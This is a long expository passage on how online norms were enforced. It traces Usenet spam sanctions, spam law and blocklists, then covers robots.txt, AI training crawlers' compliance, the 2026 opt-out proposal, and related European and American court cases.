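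The best-known target was UUNET, then the largest internet provider. On Friday 1 August 1997 a loose group of administrators began cancelling all postings from its dial-up accounts, according to CNN's *SPAMMING LEADS TO UUNET 'DEATH PENALTY'* (1997). Bell Atlantic had acted at once on a similar warning some weeks earlier. Dave Hayes, who represented a free-speech group, called the UUNET penalty the worst censorship the network had seen. In a press release the following Tuesday, UUNET (1997) said that the administrators had misunderstood its record, and that their action also blocked legitimate postings and was probably illegal. In the same release, UUNET announced that it would filter postings from senders it could not identify and stop relaying other people's mail.

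The group lifted the penalty after less than a week, citing a "dramatic decrease" in spam. *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997) quotes the group's spokesman giving several reasons for the drop, including that some spammers had moved to other providers, so not all of it can be credited to the penalty. A UUNET official insisted that the group "still broke the law" but did not clearly say which law.

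After that, a threat was often enough. Netcom, another large provider, gave in to one in February 1998 because many of its 500,000 customers used Usenet, an executive explained in Internet News' *Activists Pressure Netcom to Stop Spam* (1998). In January 2000 volunteers threatened the cable provider Excite@Home, and within a week its spam fell to about a tenth of the earlier level, according to early estimates reported by The Register (2000). The sanction still worked in May 2002, when the British broadband service blueyonder stopped its own subscribers' articles from spreading to other providers. The Register's *blueyonder escapes Usenet death row* (2002) described this as, in effect, imposing the penalty on itself.

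Threats of a Usenet Death Penalty worked on companies with many customers to lose, but the penalties also hurt people who had done nothing wrong. *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home* (Internet News, 2000) reports that the organiser of the penalty against Excite@Home conceded it would hit two Canadian partners, Rogers and Shaw, which were quite responsive to complaints. The penalty had gaps, because AOL and EarthLink ignored cancel messages.

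Volunteers did the cancelling, and the volume of spam kept growing. One administrator told reporters in 1997 that his server had handled a million messages in a day for the first time. Of those messages, 40% were spam, 40% were cancels and only 20% were legitimate. In 1998 the cancellers stopped work in protest. One of them, Chris Lewis, complained in Internet News' *Anti-Spam Moratorium Targets ISPs* that too many providers "rely on us to clean up their messes." These providers were companies with staff and budgets, and they were the second-order free riders of Axelrod's norms game. By 1999, according to Hambridge and Lunde, many administrators were turning from cancels to filters.

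E-mail needed another method, because a message goes straight to the recipient's server and there is no shared copy to cancel. In 1997 the American engineer Paul Vixie began circulating a list of the network addresses of mail servers that sent or relayed spam. When an unknown server connects, the receiving server looks up its address in such a list through the ordinary system for finding computers by name, and refuses the mail if the address is there. A lookup takes a fraction of a second, so for the first time enforcement took almost as little effort as spamming. The British campaigner Steve Linford ran another list, Spamhaus, and a register of known spammers called Rokso, which he coordinated from a houseboat on the Thames, according to a book chapter published by O'Reilly. Like the Usenet death penalty, a blocklist can block innocent customers who share a server with a spammer, and the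 people who compile it are not accountable to anyone in particular.

### The green card posting

Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, married immigration lawyers in Phoenix, Arizona, commissioned a program that posted an advertisement headed "Green Card Lottery – Final One?" to about 5,500 newsgroups on 12 April 1994. It offered help entering a US government draw for residence permits, which anyone could enter by sending in a postcard. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) explains that the program posted a separate copy to each group, so readers saw the advertisement again in each group they visited. On the Breidbart Index, which came into use later, it would have scored about 5,500, or 275 times the usual limit.

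In *Green Card Ad file (long!)*, Burk (1994) forwarded notices posted that week by Internet Direct, the lawyers' provider, and collected by George Wood, one of its subscribers. The provider received thousands of angry e-mails, more than 100 megabytes in all, and the load on its machines reached five times the previous peak. By the next morning it had disabled the couple's accounts. Its standard agreement prohibited advertising without written consent, but the lawyers pointed out that they had never signed it and threatened to sue for $250,000 if the company blocked their mail. Less than three months earlier, another provider had cut off one of them, Canter, for the same thing.

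Other users sent threats and fake requests for information, including 1,000 a day from one Australian. Much of the damage fell on Internet Direct and its other customers, whose mail slowed down or failed to arrive. Netcom, another of Canter's providers, closed his account after he said he would keep advertising this way and sell the service to others. "We do not choose to be the provider that will carry his messages," the company wrote. A Norwegian programmer, Arnt Gulbrandsen, wrote a tool for cancelling such postings, but cancelling the advertisement had no effect on people who had already read it. Tennessee later disbarred Canter, partly over the advertising, after he had stopped practising law.

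The lawyers said the posting brought in more than $100,000. Canter told *People* magazine in 2025 that it made $100,000 to $200,000 and said of the anger, "It never bothered me," according to LADbible's *'Father of spam' reveals his one regret*. Nobody has checked these figures, and the couple had an interest in a high number because they were selling a book on internet advertising and running a company, Cybersell, that offered to do it for others and dissolved within about four years. But even a tenth of that sum would have covered the cost of a programmer and a few internet accounts many times over.

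In the repeated game of two traders, honesty is worthwhile only if a cheat loses something in later dealings. R − P measures that loss. Canter and Siegel signed the advertisement with their names, address and telephone number, so the chance of detection was 1. But they had no standing on Usenet that they wanted to keep, so R − P was close to zero, and no amount of patience or detection could make compliance worthwhile. They cared only about access to the network, which they could buy again from another provider.

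They also disputed the rule itself. Their 1994 book argued that a community's "perceived behavior codes" had no legal standing where they conflicted with a real country's law, according to *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* in Issues in Science and Technology. That was a fair description of the law, since no American statute prohibited what they had done.

### What the courts did

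Providers went to court first, and they relied on property law. Cyber Promotions, a bulk mailer, kept sending advertisements to subscribers of the online service CompuServe after CompuServe told it to stop, and disguised where they came from. In February 1997, in *CompuServe v. Cyber Promotions*, a federal court in Ohio ordered Cyber Promotions to stop. The judge treated the mail as a trespass to chattels, the old claim for interfering with somebody's movable property. The mail used up disk space and processing power and drove away customers, though it did no physical damage. Nine months later, the volunteers put CompuServe itself under a Usenet Death Penalty over postings by its own customers.

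In the 1999 case *1267623 Ontario v. Nexx Online*, a customer was sending some 200,000 unsolicited e-mails a day through another provider to advertise its website. Nexx, which hosted the site, shut it down, and the customer asked the Ontario court to order it restored. The judge refused, relying on the netiquette clause in the hosting contract without needing trespass law. The court thus left in place a sanction that Nexx had already applied. The same year, Hambridge and Lunde advised providers to put the rules and penalties in the contract and require every customer to sign it before the account was opened, which would have closed Canter's loophole.

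*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) limited the trespass argument. Ken Hamidi, a former Intel employee, sent six e-mails criticising the company to as many as 35,000 of its staff over almost two years. Intel told him to stop, but he stopped writing only to employees who asked him to. The California Supreme Court ruled for him by four votes to three because the messages had neither damaged Intel's computers nor slowed them down. Property law would thus protect a server against overload but not readers against mail they hadn't asked for, and each spammer could argue that his own messages did no measurable harm.

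### What Congress allowed

By 2003, 36 American states had their own spam laws. Of these, 22 required a label such as "ADV" in the subject line and 26 let recipients sue. California and Delaware banned unsolicited commercial e-mail unless the recipient had agreed first. Online advertisers lobbied against these differing laws, according to Issues in Science and Technology. The federal CAN-SPAM Act, which President George W. Bush signed in December 2003, overrode the state laws except where they dealt with deception.

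| | Netiquette | CAN-SPAM |
|---|---|---|
| First advertisement to a stranger | Breaks the norm | Legal |
| Number of recipients | The more, the worse | No limit |
| Disguising the sender | Breaks the norm | Illegal |
| Recipient who wants no more | Should never have had to ask | Must ask, and the sender must then stop |
| Who can act against the sender | Anyone | Federal and state officials, and internet providers |

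Netiquette had required advertisers to get consent before writing, whereas CAN-SPAM required only that they stop when asked. If Canter and Siegel had e-mailed their advertisement to millions of people in 2004, they would have needed to add little more than a way to decline further messages and a clear statement that it was an advertisement, since it already gave their names, street address and telephone number. Experienced users also distrusted removal requests, the remedy Congress had chosen. Hambridge and Lunde described tests in which people sent such requests from new e-mail accounts. In over 80% of cases large amounts of spam followed, mostly from other senders, presumably because the request showed that someone read mail at that address.

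### Law or filters

Spam was growing fast before the CAN-SPAM Act. At a public forum held before the act passed, an official of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, said that people had forwarded an average of 10,000 spam messages a day to the agency in 2001, over 47,000 in 2002, and over 130,000 at the time of the forum. These counts partly reflect how many people knew where to forward their spam. Spam's share of all e-mail is a better measure, and Creative Loafing, an American weekly, put it at slightly over 60% in 2003, triple the previous year's share.

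Spam then got worse. Datamation, a technology magazine, cited an estimate of more than 80% after the act had passed. The security company MX Logic found that 97% of spam in 2004 broke the new law. Both estimates came from firms that sold spam protection, which had some reason to exaggerate the problem, but no rival figures show that the act reduced the volume of spam. Much of the mail came from abroad or from hijacked computers, and Congress gave the FTC no extra money for enforcement.

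Spam now makes up just under half of all email, or about 160 billion messages a day, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. This share is a poor guide to whether filters work, because filters act on mail after it has been sent and may even increase the share. If a filter stops 99 messages in 100, a spammer must send 100 times as many to reach the same number of people. At a hundredth of a cent per message, that raises the cost of each delivered message to one cent, which is still cheap but makes the least profitable schemes lose money. A spammer who averaged $40,000 a month between 1997 and 2000 later told ABC News' *Spam Slayer* that the business no longer paid as well.

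Some spammers faced heavy legal penalties. CircleID's *How Much Money Do Spammers Make* noted in 2006 that Texas had fined Ryan Pitylak $10 million, more than the $3 million to $4 million he had reportedly earned. Jeremy Jaynes, who made over $10 million, received a prison sentence under a Virginia law, but the state's highest court threw out the conviction in 2008 because the law also covered anonymous political and religious mail. A few dozen such cases could not deter spammers the authorities never identified.

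In November 2008 two network companies applied the old Usenet sanction of exclusion when they cut off McColo, a Californian hosting firm whose machines controlled large numbers of hijacked computers. Spam worldwide fell by roughly two-thirds in one day, but it recovered within months as the spammers found other hosts. Courts generally did not interfere with private exclusion. When the bulk mailer e360 Insight sued Spamhaus for listing it, it first won $11.7 million because Spamhaus had stopped defending the case, but by 2011 an appeals court had cut the award to $3.

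Most of the relief that readers noticed came from filters and blocklists. The law's main contribution was to leave providers free to use them.

### The rules that died and the courtesies that lived

People no longer observe the ban on advertising to strangers or follow the advice to read for a month or two before posting. Much of the community that taught newcomers this advice is also gone. Google Groups, for years the easiest way into Usenet, stopped exchanging articles with it in February 2024.

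Several of the six conditions for a norm to survive had failed at once. Usenet's regulars had continuing dealings with each other but not with the advertisers. Dave Crocker, one of the engineers who shaped the format of e-mail, remarked in *Why is there (still) spam...?* (2025) that accountability is much easier in a "small, tightly-knit, closed society" than in a large and open one. Forged headers made violations hard to trace, and cancelling messages wore out the volunteers who did it. The most damaging problem was the gain from defecting, because sending cost almost nothing and a handful of buyers paid for a million messages. The rule itself was comparatively clear, because copies can be counted. There was no fallback in 1994, but blocklists and filters later provided a technical one.

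People still follow smaller courtesies from the same documents. They read a message in capitals as shouting, as Hambridge described in 1995, and expect the subject line to match the contents. Breaking these rules gains nothing, everyone who reads the message notices, and the offender often has to deal with the same colleagues or group members the next day. In 1986 Bishop asked people discussing books and films to put the word "spoiler" in the subject line before giving away a plot, and strangers on discussion sites still do.

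## Robots.txt: a request kept while both sides gained from it

For about 25 years, most search engine companies obeyed robots.txt although nobody could make them. Unlike the spammers who ignored netiquette, they had something to lose, because they wanted websites' pages and the websites wanted the visitors that search engines sent. Companies that train AI models want the same pages but send far fewer visitors, and since about 2023 many website owners have stopped relying on the file alone.

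### How a crawler reads the file

The owner of a website puts the file at a fixed address, such as example.org/robots.txt, where every crawler knows to look. A short one might contain these lines:

```
User-agent: Googlebot
Disallow: /search/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /search/
Disallow: /photos/
Allow: /photos/press/
```

Each User-agent line names a crawler and opens a group of rules for it. Googlebot gathers pages for Google's search engine, GPTBot gathers training text for OpenAI, and the asterisk stands for every crawler the file doesn't name. A compliant crawler downloads the file first, looks for the group with its own name and ignores the others. Googlebot may therefore fetch the photos on this site, because the ban on them is in a group for other crawlers. The single slash in GPTBot's group covers every address on the site, so GPTBot may fetch only robots.txt.

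ClaudeBot, which gathers training text for Anthropic, has no group here, so it follows the one with the asterisk. In that group, the ban on /photos/ and the permission for /photos/press/ both match the address /photos/press/logo.png. The longer rule applies, so ClaudeBot may fetch the logo. If the two were equally long, the permission would apply. A crawler may also fetch any address that no rule matches, so site owners have to list whatever they want to refuse.

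Koster's 1994 text had only the User-agent and Disallow lines. The 2022 standard, RFC 9309, added Allow and specified what crawlers should do when they can't get the file. If the file doesn't exist, the crawler may fetch everything. If the server is failing, the crawler must treat the whole site as disallowed. Crawlers should not rely on a saved copy for more than 24 hours. The standard leaves out Crawl-delay, a line that sets how many seconds crawlers should wait between requests, though many sites use it.

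Only the crawler applies the rules in robots.txt. The server in the example would send GPTBot any page it requested, just as it would to a person using a browser. Crawlers also supply their own names, so anyone can write a program that identifies itself as Googlebot.

### What search engines got out of it

The first known crawler dates from 1993, when a student at MIT wrote one to measure the growth of the web, according to Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. By February 1994 Koster had seen enough crawlers on his own server to propose a remedy on a mailing list that most people who wrote crawlers read. The text the list's members agreed on that June listed the problems. Crawlers sent requests in rapid bursts, downloaded the same files repeatedly, wandered into endless trees of generated pages, and triggered scripts that did things such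 as casting votes.

Most of these mistakes wasted the crawler's time as well as the server's. A search engine gains nothing from a million copies of an empty calendar page, so a file that steered its crawler away from them helped the search engine too. The gain from defecting by ignoring the file, T − R in the repeated game, was small and often negative.

Search engines gave up more by obeying the file once owners used it to exclude pages that people might have wanted to find. By then the two sides had a trade worth protecting. *aipref update*, a post on recent standards work, explains that many sites exist to reach a human audience and fund themselves by showing it advertisements. Search engines brought that audience. They also returned to each site every few days or even every few minutes, and each visit left a line in the server's log, so the two sides dealt with each other continually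 and violations were likely to be detected. Google also published a way for site owners to check whether a visitor calling itself Googlebot came from Google.

A small shop that banned Googlebot would lose many of its customers, while Google would hardly notice. But Google needed site owners in general to allow crawling, and a reputation for ignoring their wishes would have invited blocks from thousands of sites at once.

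### Bidder's Edge and the Internet Archive

Bidder's Edge, the defendant in the eBay case of 2000, let people search many auction sites in one place. It had discussed a licence with eBay, but eBay wanted it to query the site only when a customer ran a search, and Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings in bulk. It went ahead without a licence and sent about 100,000 requests a day, roughly 1.5% of eBay's total. eBay used its robots.txt to tell crawlers to stay away. When that failed, eBay blocked 169 network addresses, but Bidder's Edge switched to others.

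Bidder's Edge was the kind of defector Lemley had in mind. It competed with eBay for visitors instead of sending it more, so eBay's displeasure was no threat to it. The judge found that the load on eBay's servers did little harm by itself, but he worried that other firms would follow if he let Bidder's Edge continue, and he ordered it to stop. The two companies settled before an appeals court could review the order. In 2003, *Intel v. Hamidi* made claims like eBay's harder to win.

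The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, stopped obeying robots.txt for a different reason. Its Wayback Machine shows old copies of web pages, and for years it applied a site's current robots.txt to the old copies too. If a company folded and the new owner of its address banned crawlers, the old copies of the company's site disappeared from public view. In April 2017 the Archive announced that it had stopped consulting the file on American government and military sites some months earlier and meant to do the same more widely. It argued that site owners had written their files for search engines. People could still write to ask it to remove pages.

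Like a defector, the Internet Archive gained by breaking the norm, but it did so openly, gave site owners another way to refuse, and suffered little for it. Few owners lost anything when a library kept a copy of a page they had once published.

### Training takes the pages and sends few visitors

In 2023 OpenAI gave its training crawler a public name, GPTBot, and told site owners how to refuse it. Other developers did much the same. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of AI crawler. Some gather training data, some build indexes for AI search engines, and some are user-triggered fetchers, which load a page when someone asks an assistant about it.

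A training crawler offers a site's owner very little in return. The developer uses the text to train a model, which later answers questions without sending anybody to the pages it learned from. In June 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, counted how many pages each company's crawlers fetched for every visitor that the company's services sent back. The figure was 14 for Google, about 1,700 for OpenAI and about 73,000 for Anthropic. These numbers overstate the gap somewhat, because visits from phone apps often don't show where they came from. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since it sells tools for blocking crawlers. But even if the figures were off by a factor of ten, OpenAI and Anthropic would still send back far fewer visitors per page fetched than Google.

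The repeated game has also changed because a developer gets much of what it wants from a site in one pass, and it keeps the text even if the owner bans its crawler the next day. Exclusion used to be a penalty for a search engine because its copy of a news site is worthless within a week, but a developer that already has ten years of articles loses access only to new ones.

Website owners reacted quickly. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) audited the robots.txt files and terms of service of 14,000 domains whose pages make up large public training sets. In a single year, owners put about 5% of all the text in C4, one of these sets, completely off limits to AI crawlers, along with more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Their terms of service restricted far more, about 45% of C4, so many sites' terms prohibited crawling that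 their robots.txt files allowed. OpenAI's crawlers faced the most bans, and other developers' crawlers could often take pages that GPTBot could not, because owners had not heard of them. These figures cover the first rush of bans in 2023 and 2024. Liu and colleagues, who tracked popular sites for longer, found that bans surged at first and then increased slowly. More than 10% of these sites had banned AI crawlers by name. A few later removed the ban, probably after signing licensing deals, which restore the exchange sites had with search engines but provide money instead of visitors.

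Most people with work to protect are not large publishers. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Many wanted to use it once they learned what it did, but most did not trust AI companies to respect it, and many couldn't edit the file because a hosting service controlled it. Other signals are less widely used. DeviantArt, an art-sharing site, proposed a "noai" tag that owners can add to a page's code. When the researchers checked the 10,000 most popular domains in October 2024, 17 used it.

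### Do crawlers obey?

Kim and colleagues, at Duke University, ran the largest controlled test. They collected 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in February and March 2025, and identified 130 crawlers that declared a name. On one busy site they ran an experiment, putting up four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each:

- The ordinary file, which closed three minor addresses and served as the baseline.
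- The same file with a request to wait 30 seconds between pages.
- A file that let most crawlers into one section of the site and nowhere else.
- A file that banned most crawlers from everything.

In the last two versions, eight crawlers, including those of Google, Microsoft's Bing and Yandex, kept their ordinary access at the university's request. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the big search engines behave under a ban.

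The researchers scored each crawler between 0 and 1. For the delay, the score is the share of gaps between one request and the next that lasted at least 30 seconds. If a crawler's 11 requests leave 10 gaps and six of them are long enough, it scores 0.6. For the file with one open section, it is the share of requests that went to that section or to robots.txt. For the full ban, only requests for robots.txt count as compliant, so a crawler that fetched the file five times and other pages 15 times scores 0.25. Average scores fell as the rules tightened:

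| Crawler | Has its operator promised to obey? | 30-second delay | One open section | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Yes | 0.63 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Yes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Applebot (Apple) | Yes | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | No | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Average of all crawlers, weighted by traffic | | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

A high average score doesn't always show that a crawler obeyed robots.txt. A crawler that visits once an hour automatically keeps a 30-second gap, and the researchers counted a crawler that came only once as fully compliant. Some programs scored well on the delay without ever opening robots.txt, such as the one that fetches images for the chat service Slack, at 0.98. Each score therefore has to be compared with how the crawler behaved without the request. ClaudeBot's 0.48 on the delay was not statistically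 different from that baseline, but its perfect scores on the two stricter files were, as were all three of GPTBot's scores.

Weighting by traffic distorts the figure for the full ban in the other direction. An obedient crawler reads the ban and leaves, so it adds only a request or two to the total, while a disobedient one may add thousands. The researchers also dropped crawlers that made fewer than five requests, which would exclude those that fully obeyed the ban. The 0.26 therefore better describes the traffic a banned site still receives than the share of crawlers that disobey.

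Impostors using false names could also have made honest crawlers appear to disobey robots.txt. To estimate how often this happened, Kim and colleagues checked which network each request came from. More than 99% of GPTBot's requests came from a single Microsoft network, so one from a Turkish telecom company was probably from an impostor. They found 18 crawlers with a few requests from unlikely networks like this. Googlebot's name appeared on as many as two dozen networks, but only 33 of its 9,103 requests came from the unlikely ones. Impostors explain little of the disobedience in these data. However, the university already filters out some suspicious visitors, and a site without such a filter may see many more impostors.

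Another possible explanation for Apple's low score is its documented policy that Applebot follows Googlebot's rules when a file has a group for Googlebot but none for Applebot. The experiment's two strict files let Googlebot go almost anywhere, so under this policy Applebot could too. Doing so would still have broken the 2022 standard, under which Applebot should have used the group with the asterisk. On their own test sites, Liu and colleagues found that Applebot obeyed robots.txt.

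ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, had made no promise about its crawler, and Bytespider scored lower under each of the three rules than at the baseline. Liu and colleagues also found that Bytespider ignored robots.txt, while the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Common Crawl (a non-profit that publishes copies of the web) respected it. Large companies mostly keep their written promises, at least under their crawlers' declared names. Regulators, plaintiffs and journalists watch them. The worst scores in the Duke data came from software with no reputation to protect, such as automated browsers without a name of their own, which scored 0.01 under the full ban.

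A crawler also has to reread the file to notice a change, and fewer than 40% of AI search crawlers and AI assistants did so at least once a week. More recently, *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had made about a billion requests in 30 days to more than 50 publishers' sites, and that only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt, according to a count by the analytics firm ScalePost. That share is less bad than it sounds, because it amounts to 1.5 million requests, or about 1,000 a day for each of 50 sites, and a crawler needs to read the file only once a day to follow the 2022 standard.

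### Blocking instead of asking

A site can also refuse to serve a crawler. Its server, or a company such as Cloudflare that stands between the server and the public, checks each request's declared name, its network address and the program's behavior, and sends an error message or a puzzle instead of the page. In July 2024 Cloudflare gave its customers a single switch for blocking AI crawlers. A year later it began blocking them by default on newly registered sites and started testing a system that lets sites charge crawlers for each page.

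Cloudflare's new setting reversed the robots.txt default for a large part of the web by treating an owner's inaction as refusal rather than permission. Like e-mail blocklists, it also spread the cost of keeping a list current, since one company now does this for millions of sites.

Liu and colleagues tested such services and found that they gave stronger protection than robots.txt but missed some AI crawlers. The services also could not stop training by Google, Meta or Webz.io, a data supplier. Google, for example, lets owners list the name Google-Extended in robots.txt to keep their pages out of the training of its Gemini models, but no crawler uses that name. Googlebot collects the pages, and Google then checks the file to see what it may do with them. A blocking service could only shut out Googlebot itself, which would remove the site from Google's search results, so an owner who wants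 to stay in those results has to trust Google to honor the request.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of hiding its crawlers. Cloudflare's engineers had registered new domains that no search engine listed, banned every crawler in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity about the contents, which it described in detail. When they blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, requests arrived from a program that posed as the Chrome browser on a Mac and used network addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated that this program sent 3 to 6 million requests a day across Cloudflare's network, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared crawlers. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

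Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of an outside browser service, and that fetching a page for a person who has just asked about it isn't crawling. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in alarming site owners, and its traffic estimate depends on attributing requests correctly. But nobody else could easily have known of the new domains, and Perplexity described pages whose owner had told every automated visitor to stay out. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots so that the sites it serves would no longer let the declared crawlers through on that basis.

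Blocking also harms people outside the dispute. Longpre and colleagues worried that the bans would cut off academic researchers and public archives along with the AI companies. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, Noble (2026) made a similar objection in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, noting that people also use crawlers to find, preserve and analyse public information.

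### A single opt-out for training

Robots.txt makes it hard for site owners to appear in search results but stay out of training data, because they have to know the name of every crawler and what each one does with the pages. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body behind RFC 9309, set up a working group called AI Preferences, or AIPREF, in early 2025 to give owners a better vocabulary. One early proposal, the IETF's *Short Usage Strings for AI* (2025), would have let a site write just "ai=n,search=y".

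Nearly two years later the group has adopted two drafts, one defining the terms and one on how to put them in robots.txt, but has finished neither. Cooper (2026) reports in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that members have come close to agreeing on what "AI training" means and, after more heated argument, have mostly agreed on "search". They are still arguing over a third category, the use of a page when a model answers a question. The delay is understandable because Google and Microsoft both run search engines that now write answers as well as list links, so a line between search and AI use would divide their own products.

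On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would not wait. Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a ten-page draft that day, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, and each company undertook to honour it. It gives owners one way to refuse training to every participating company. The example in the draft, which Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces, opts a whole site out of training apart from its press kit:

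```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The User-Agent line normally holds a crawler's name, but here it holds a purpose. The rest follows the ordinary rules, including the longest-match rule. This is practical because crawlers' existing software can read such a group. The working group's own draft has a similar mechanism, but fewer of the crawlers now in use could read it without changes. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software, for instance, discards any line in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise.

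The new name has a catch for owners who think they have already refused. The asterisk group never applies to it, so a site that bans every crawler from every page has still stated no preference about training under the new scheme. Owners have to add the new group, and the four companies will start reading it at different times:

| Company | Start date | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Offers a separate setting for using pages in AI answers |
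| Google | Early 2027 | Treats the signal as a ban on Google-Extended |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Keeps its existing crawler controls as well |
| Anthropic | None given; work has begun | |
| Meta | No commitment | |

Microsoft is also retiring the older tags that some sites use to refuse it. Owners who rely on them must set the new preferences by 1 March 2027 or lose their restrictions, according to Schwartz's *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (2026). At Google, the signal will also affect grounding (looking up pages while composing an answer) in the Gemini app, because Google-Extended controls both training and grounding. A site that refuses training will disappear from those answers too unless its file has separate rules for Google-Extended, according to Google's announcement in Schwartz's *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*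 (2026).

Google-Extended does not cover AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of Google's search results (Rijo, *Explaining Google-Extended*, 2026). Google described a separate control for its AI search features in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* (June 2026). Google had been under pressure from Britain's competition regulator, which had consulted on requirements for Google Search that included such controls.

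The draft has no formal standing at the IETF. Anyone may submit one, and individuals submit more than 1,000 each year. This one expires on 3 May 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it. Cooper thinks it may become the standard in practice anyway, because the companies behind it include the two that run nearly all web search. She also notes that those two could have offered an equally simple signal for search but did not.

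Publishers' representatives were less impressed. Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that works on standards, called a joint announcement before any IETF review "the antithesis" of how standards should be made. He also objected that the draft, as he reads it, still treats silence as consent. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent sites, called the signal "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying text from other firms' scrapers or using Common Crawl's copies. He still thought the signal was worth having as one more control.

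A harder problem is that nobody outside the company can see a violation. A site owner can see in the server's log that GPTBot fetched a forbidden page, but not whether Google trained a model on a page that Googlebot was allowed to fetch for search. On 22 October 2026, eight days before the announcement, *Google's Illyes* (Southern, 2026) reported Google's explanation that robots.txt covers crawling, not what happens to the content afterwards. The new signal puts instructions about use into a file designed for access, and in the repeated game this lowers q, the chance of being caught. A leak or a lawsuit can still expose a company, which is probably why the promise is worth more from the four companies that made it than it would be from an unknown scraper.

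Some participants in the working group have since raised competition law, an obvious question when rivals act together. On 25 November 2026 the group's chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, told members to take such concerns to the IETF's lawyers. In *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns* (2026), Nottingham wrote that the chairs would treat sustained antitrust arguments as out of scope and disruptive. This keeps the technical work moving, but publishers who object to the companies' market power can't argue that case in the group that is writing the definitions.

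### The file in court

European law gives a robots.txt file a legal effect that its inventors never planned. A 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has expressly reserved that right. For online material, the directive suggests reserving it by "machine-readable means". Research organisations may copy for scientific purposes even if the owner objects, but a commercial developer who ignores a valid opt-out commits an infringement that a court can punish.

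In October 2024 an Amsterdam court heard a claim by several Dutch publishers against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. The publishers' robots.txt files had banned GPTBot and a few other AI crawlers by name. The court held that this was not a valid reservation against HowardsHome, whose crawler the files didn't list. A file that works by naming crawlers therefore has no effect, in law or in practice, on any crawler the owner doesn't know about. The new signal names a purpose instead, so a European court could well read it as a reservation against every developer, including Meta, which never agreed to honour it.

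A German case tested whether a refusal written in ordinary language counts as machine-readable. Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit that had used one of his pictures in building a public set of nearly six billion links to images with captions. The agency that displayed the picture prohibited automated copying in its terms of use, in ordinary English. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the exception for research, but remarked that a sentence in ordinary language might count as machine-readable now that software can understand it. The appeals court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but found that the notice had not been machine-readable by the technology of 2021, when LAION did its copying. Until the highest courts rule, the safer choice for an owner is a refusal that a simple program can parse, and robots.txt is the most familiar form.

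The European Union's AI Act builds on the directive by requiring every developer of a general-purpose model to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. The copyright chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to do this. Developers who sign the chapter commit to using crawlers that follow RFC 9309 and to respecting other suitable machine-readable signals. They also promise not to get around paywalls and similar barriers, to avoid sites known for piracy, and to give copyright holders a way to complain.

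The code is voluntary, but the duty under the act is binding, and signing is the simplest way to show compliance. Most of the large American and European developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. From August 2026, the act lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the companies that signed, a regulator now backs a norm that came from a 1994 mailing list. According to Cooper, the drafting of the code also helped prompt engineers to improve that norm through the AIPREF work.

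American courts have given the file less weight. They first had to decide whether a site owner who doesn't opt out of copying has permitted it. In 2006 a federal court in Nevada held in *Field v. Google* that an author had in effect permitted Google to keep copies of his pages, because he knew how to tell it not to and chose not to. In 2013 a New York judge refused to extend that reasoning when Meltwater, a media-monitoring firm, argued that the Associated Press had licensed its articles by not banning crawlers. She reasoned that a copyright holder shouldn't have to use robots.txt to keep its rights.

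LinkedIn's robots.txt banned most crawlers when hiQ, a data company, copied public profiles from the site. In 2022 a federal appeals court thought this was unlikely to break the main American law against hacking, since anyone with a browser could see the same pages. A site owner could also try the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which makes it illegal to circumvent a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. In 2007 a Pennsylvania court accepted that robots.txt could be such a measure in one unusual setting. The Internet Archive had promised to hide a site's old pages in its Wayback Machine if the site's robots.txt called for it, and its software enforced this, so the file controlled access to those pages. The defendants, who had viewed such pages, won anyway because the Archive's servers had malfunctioned and shown them the pages without any trick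 on their part.

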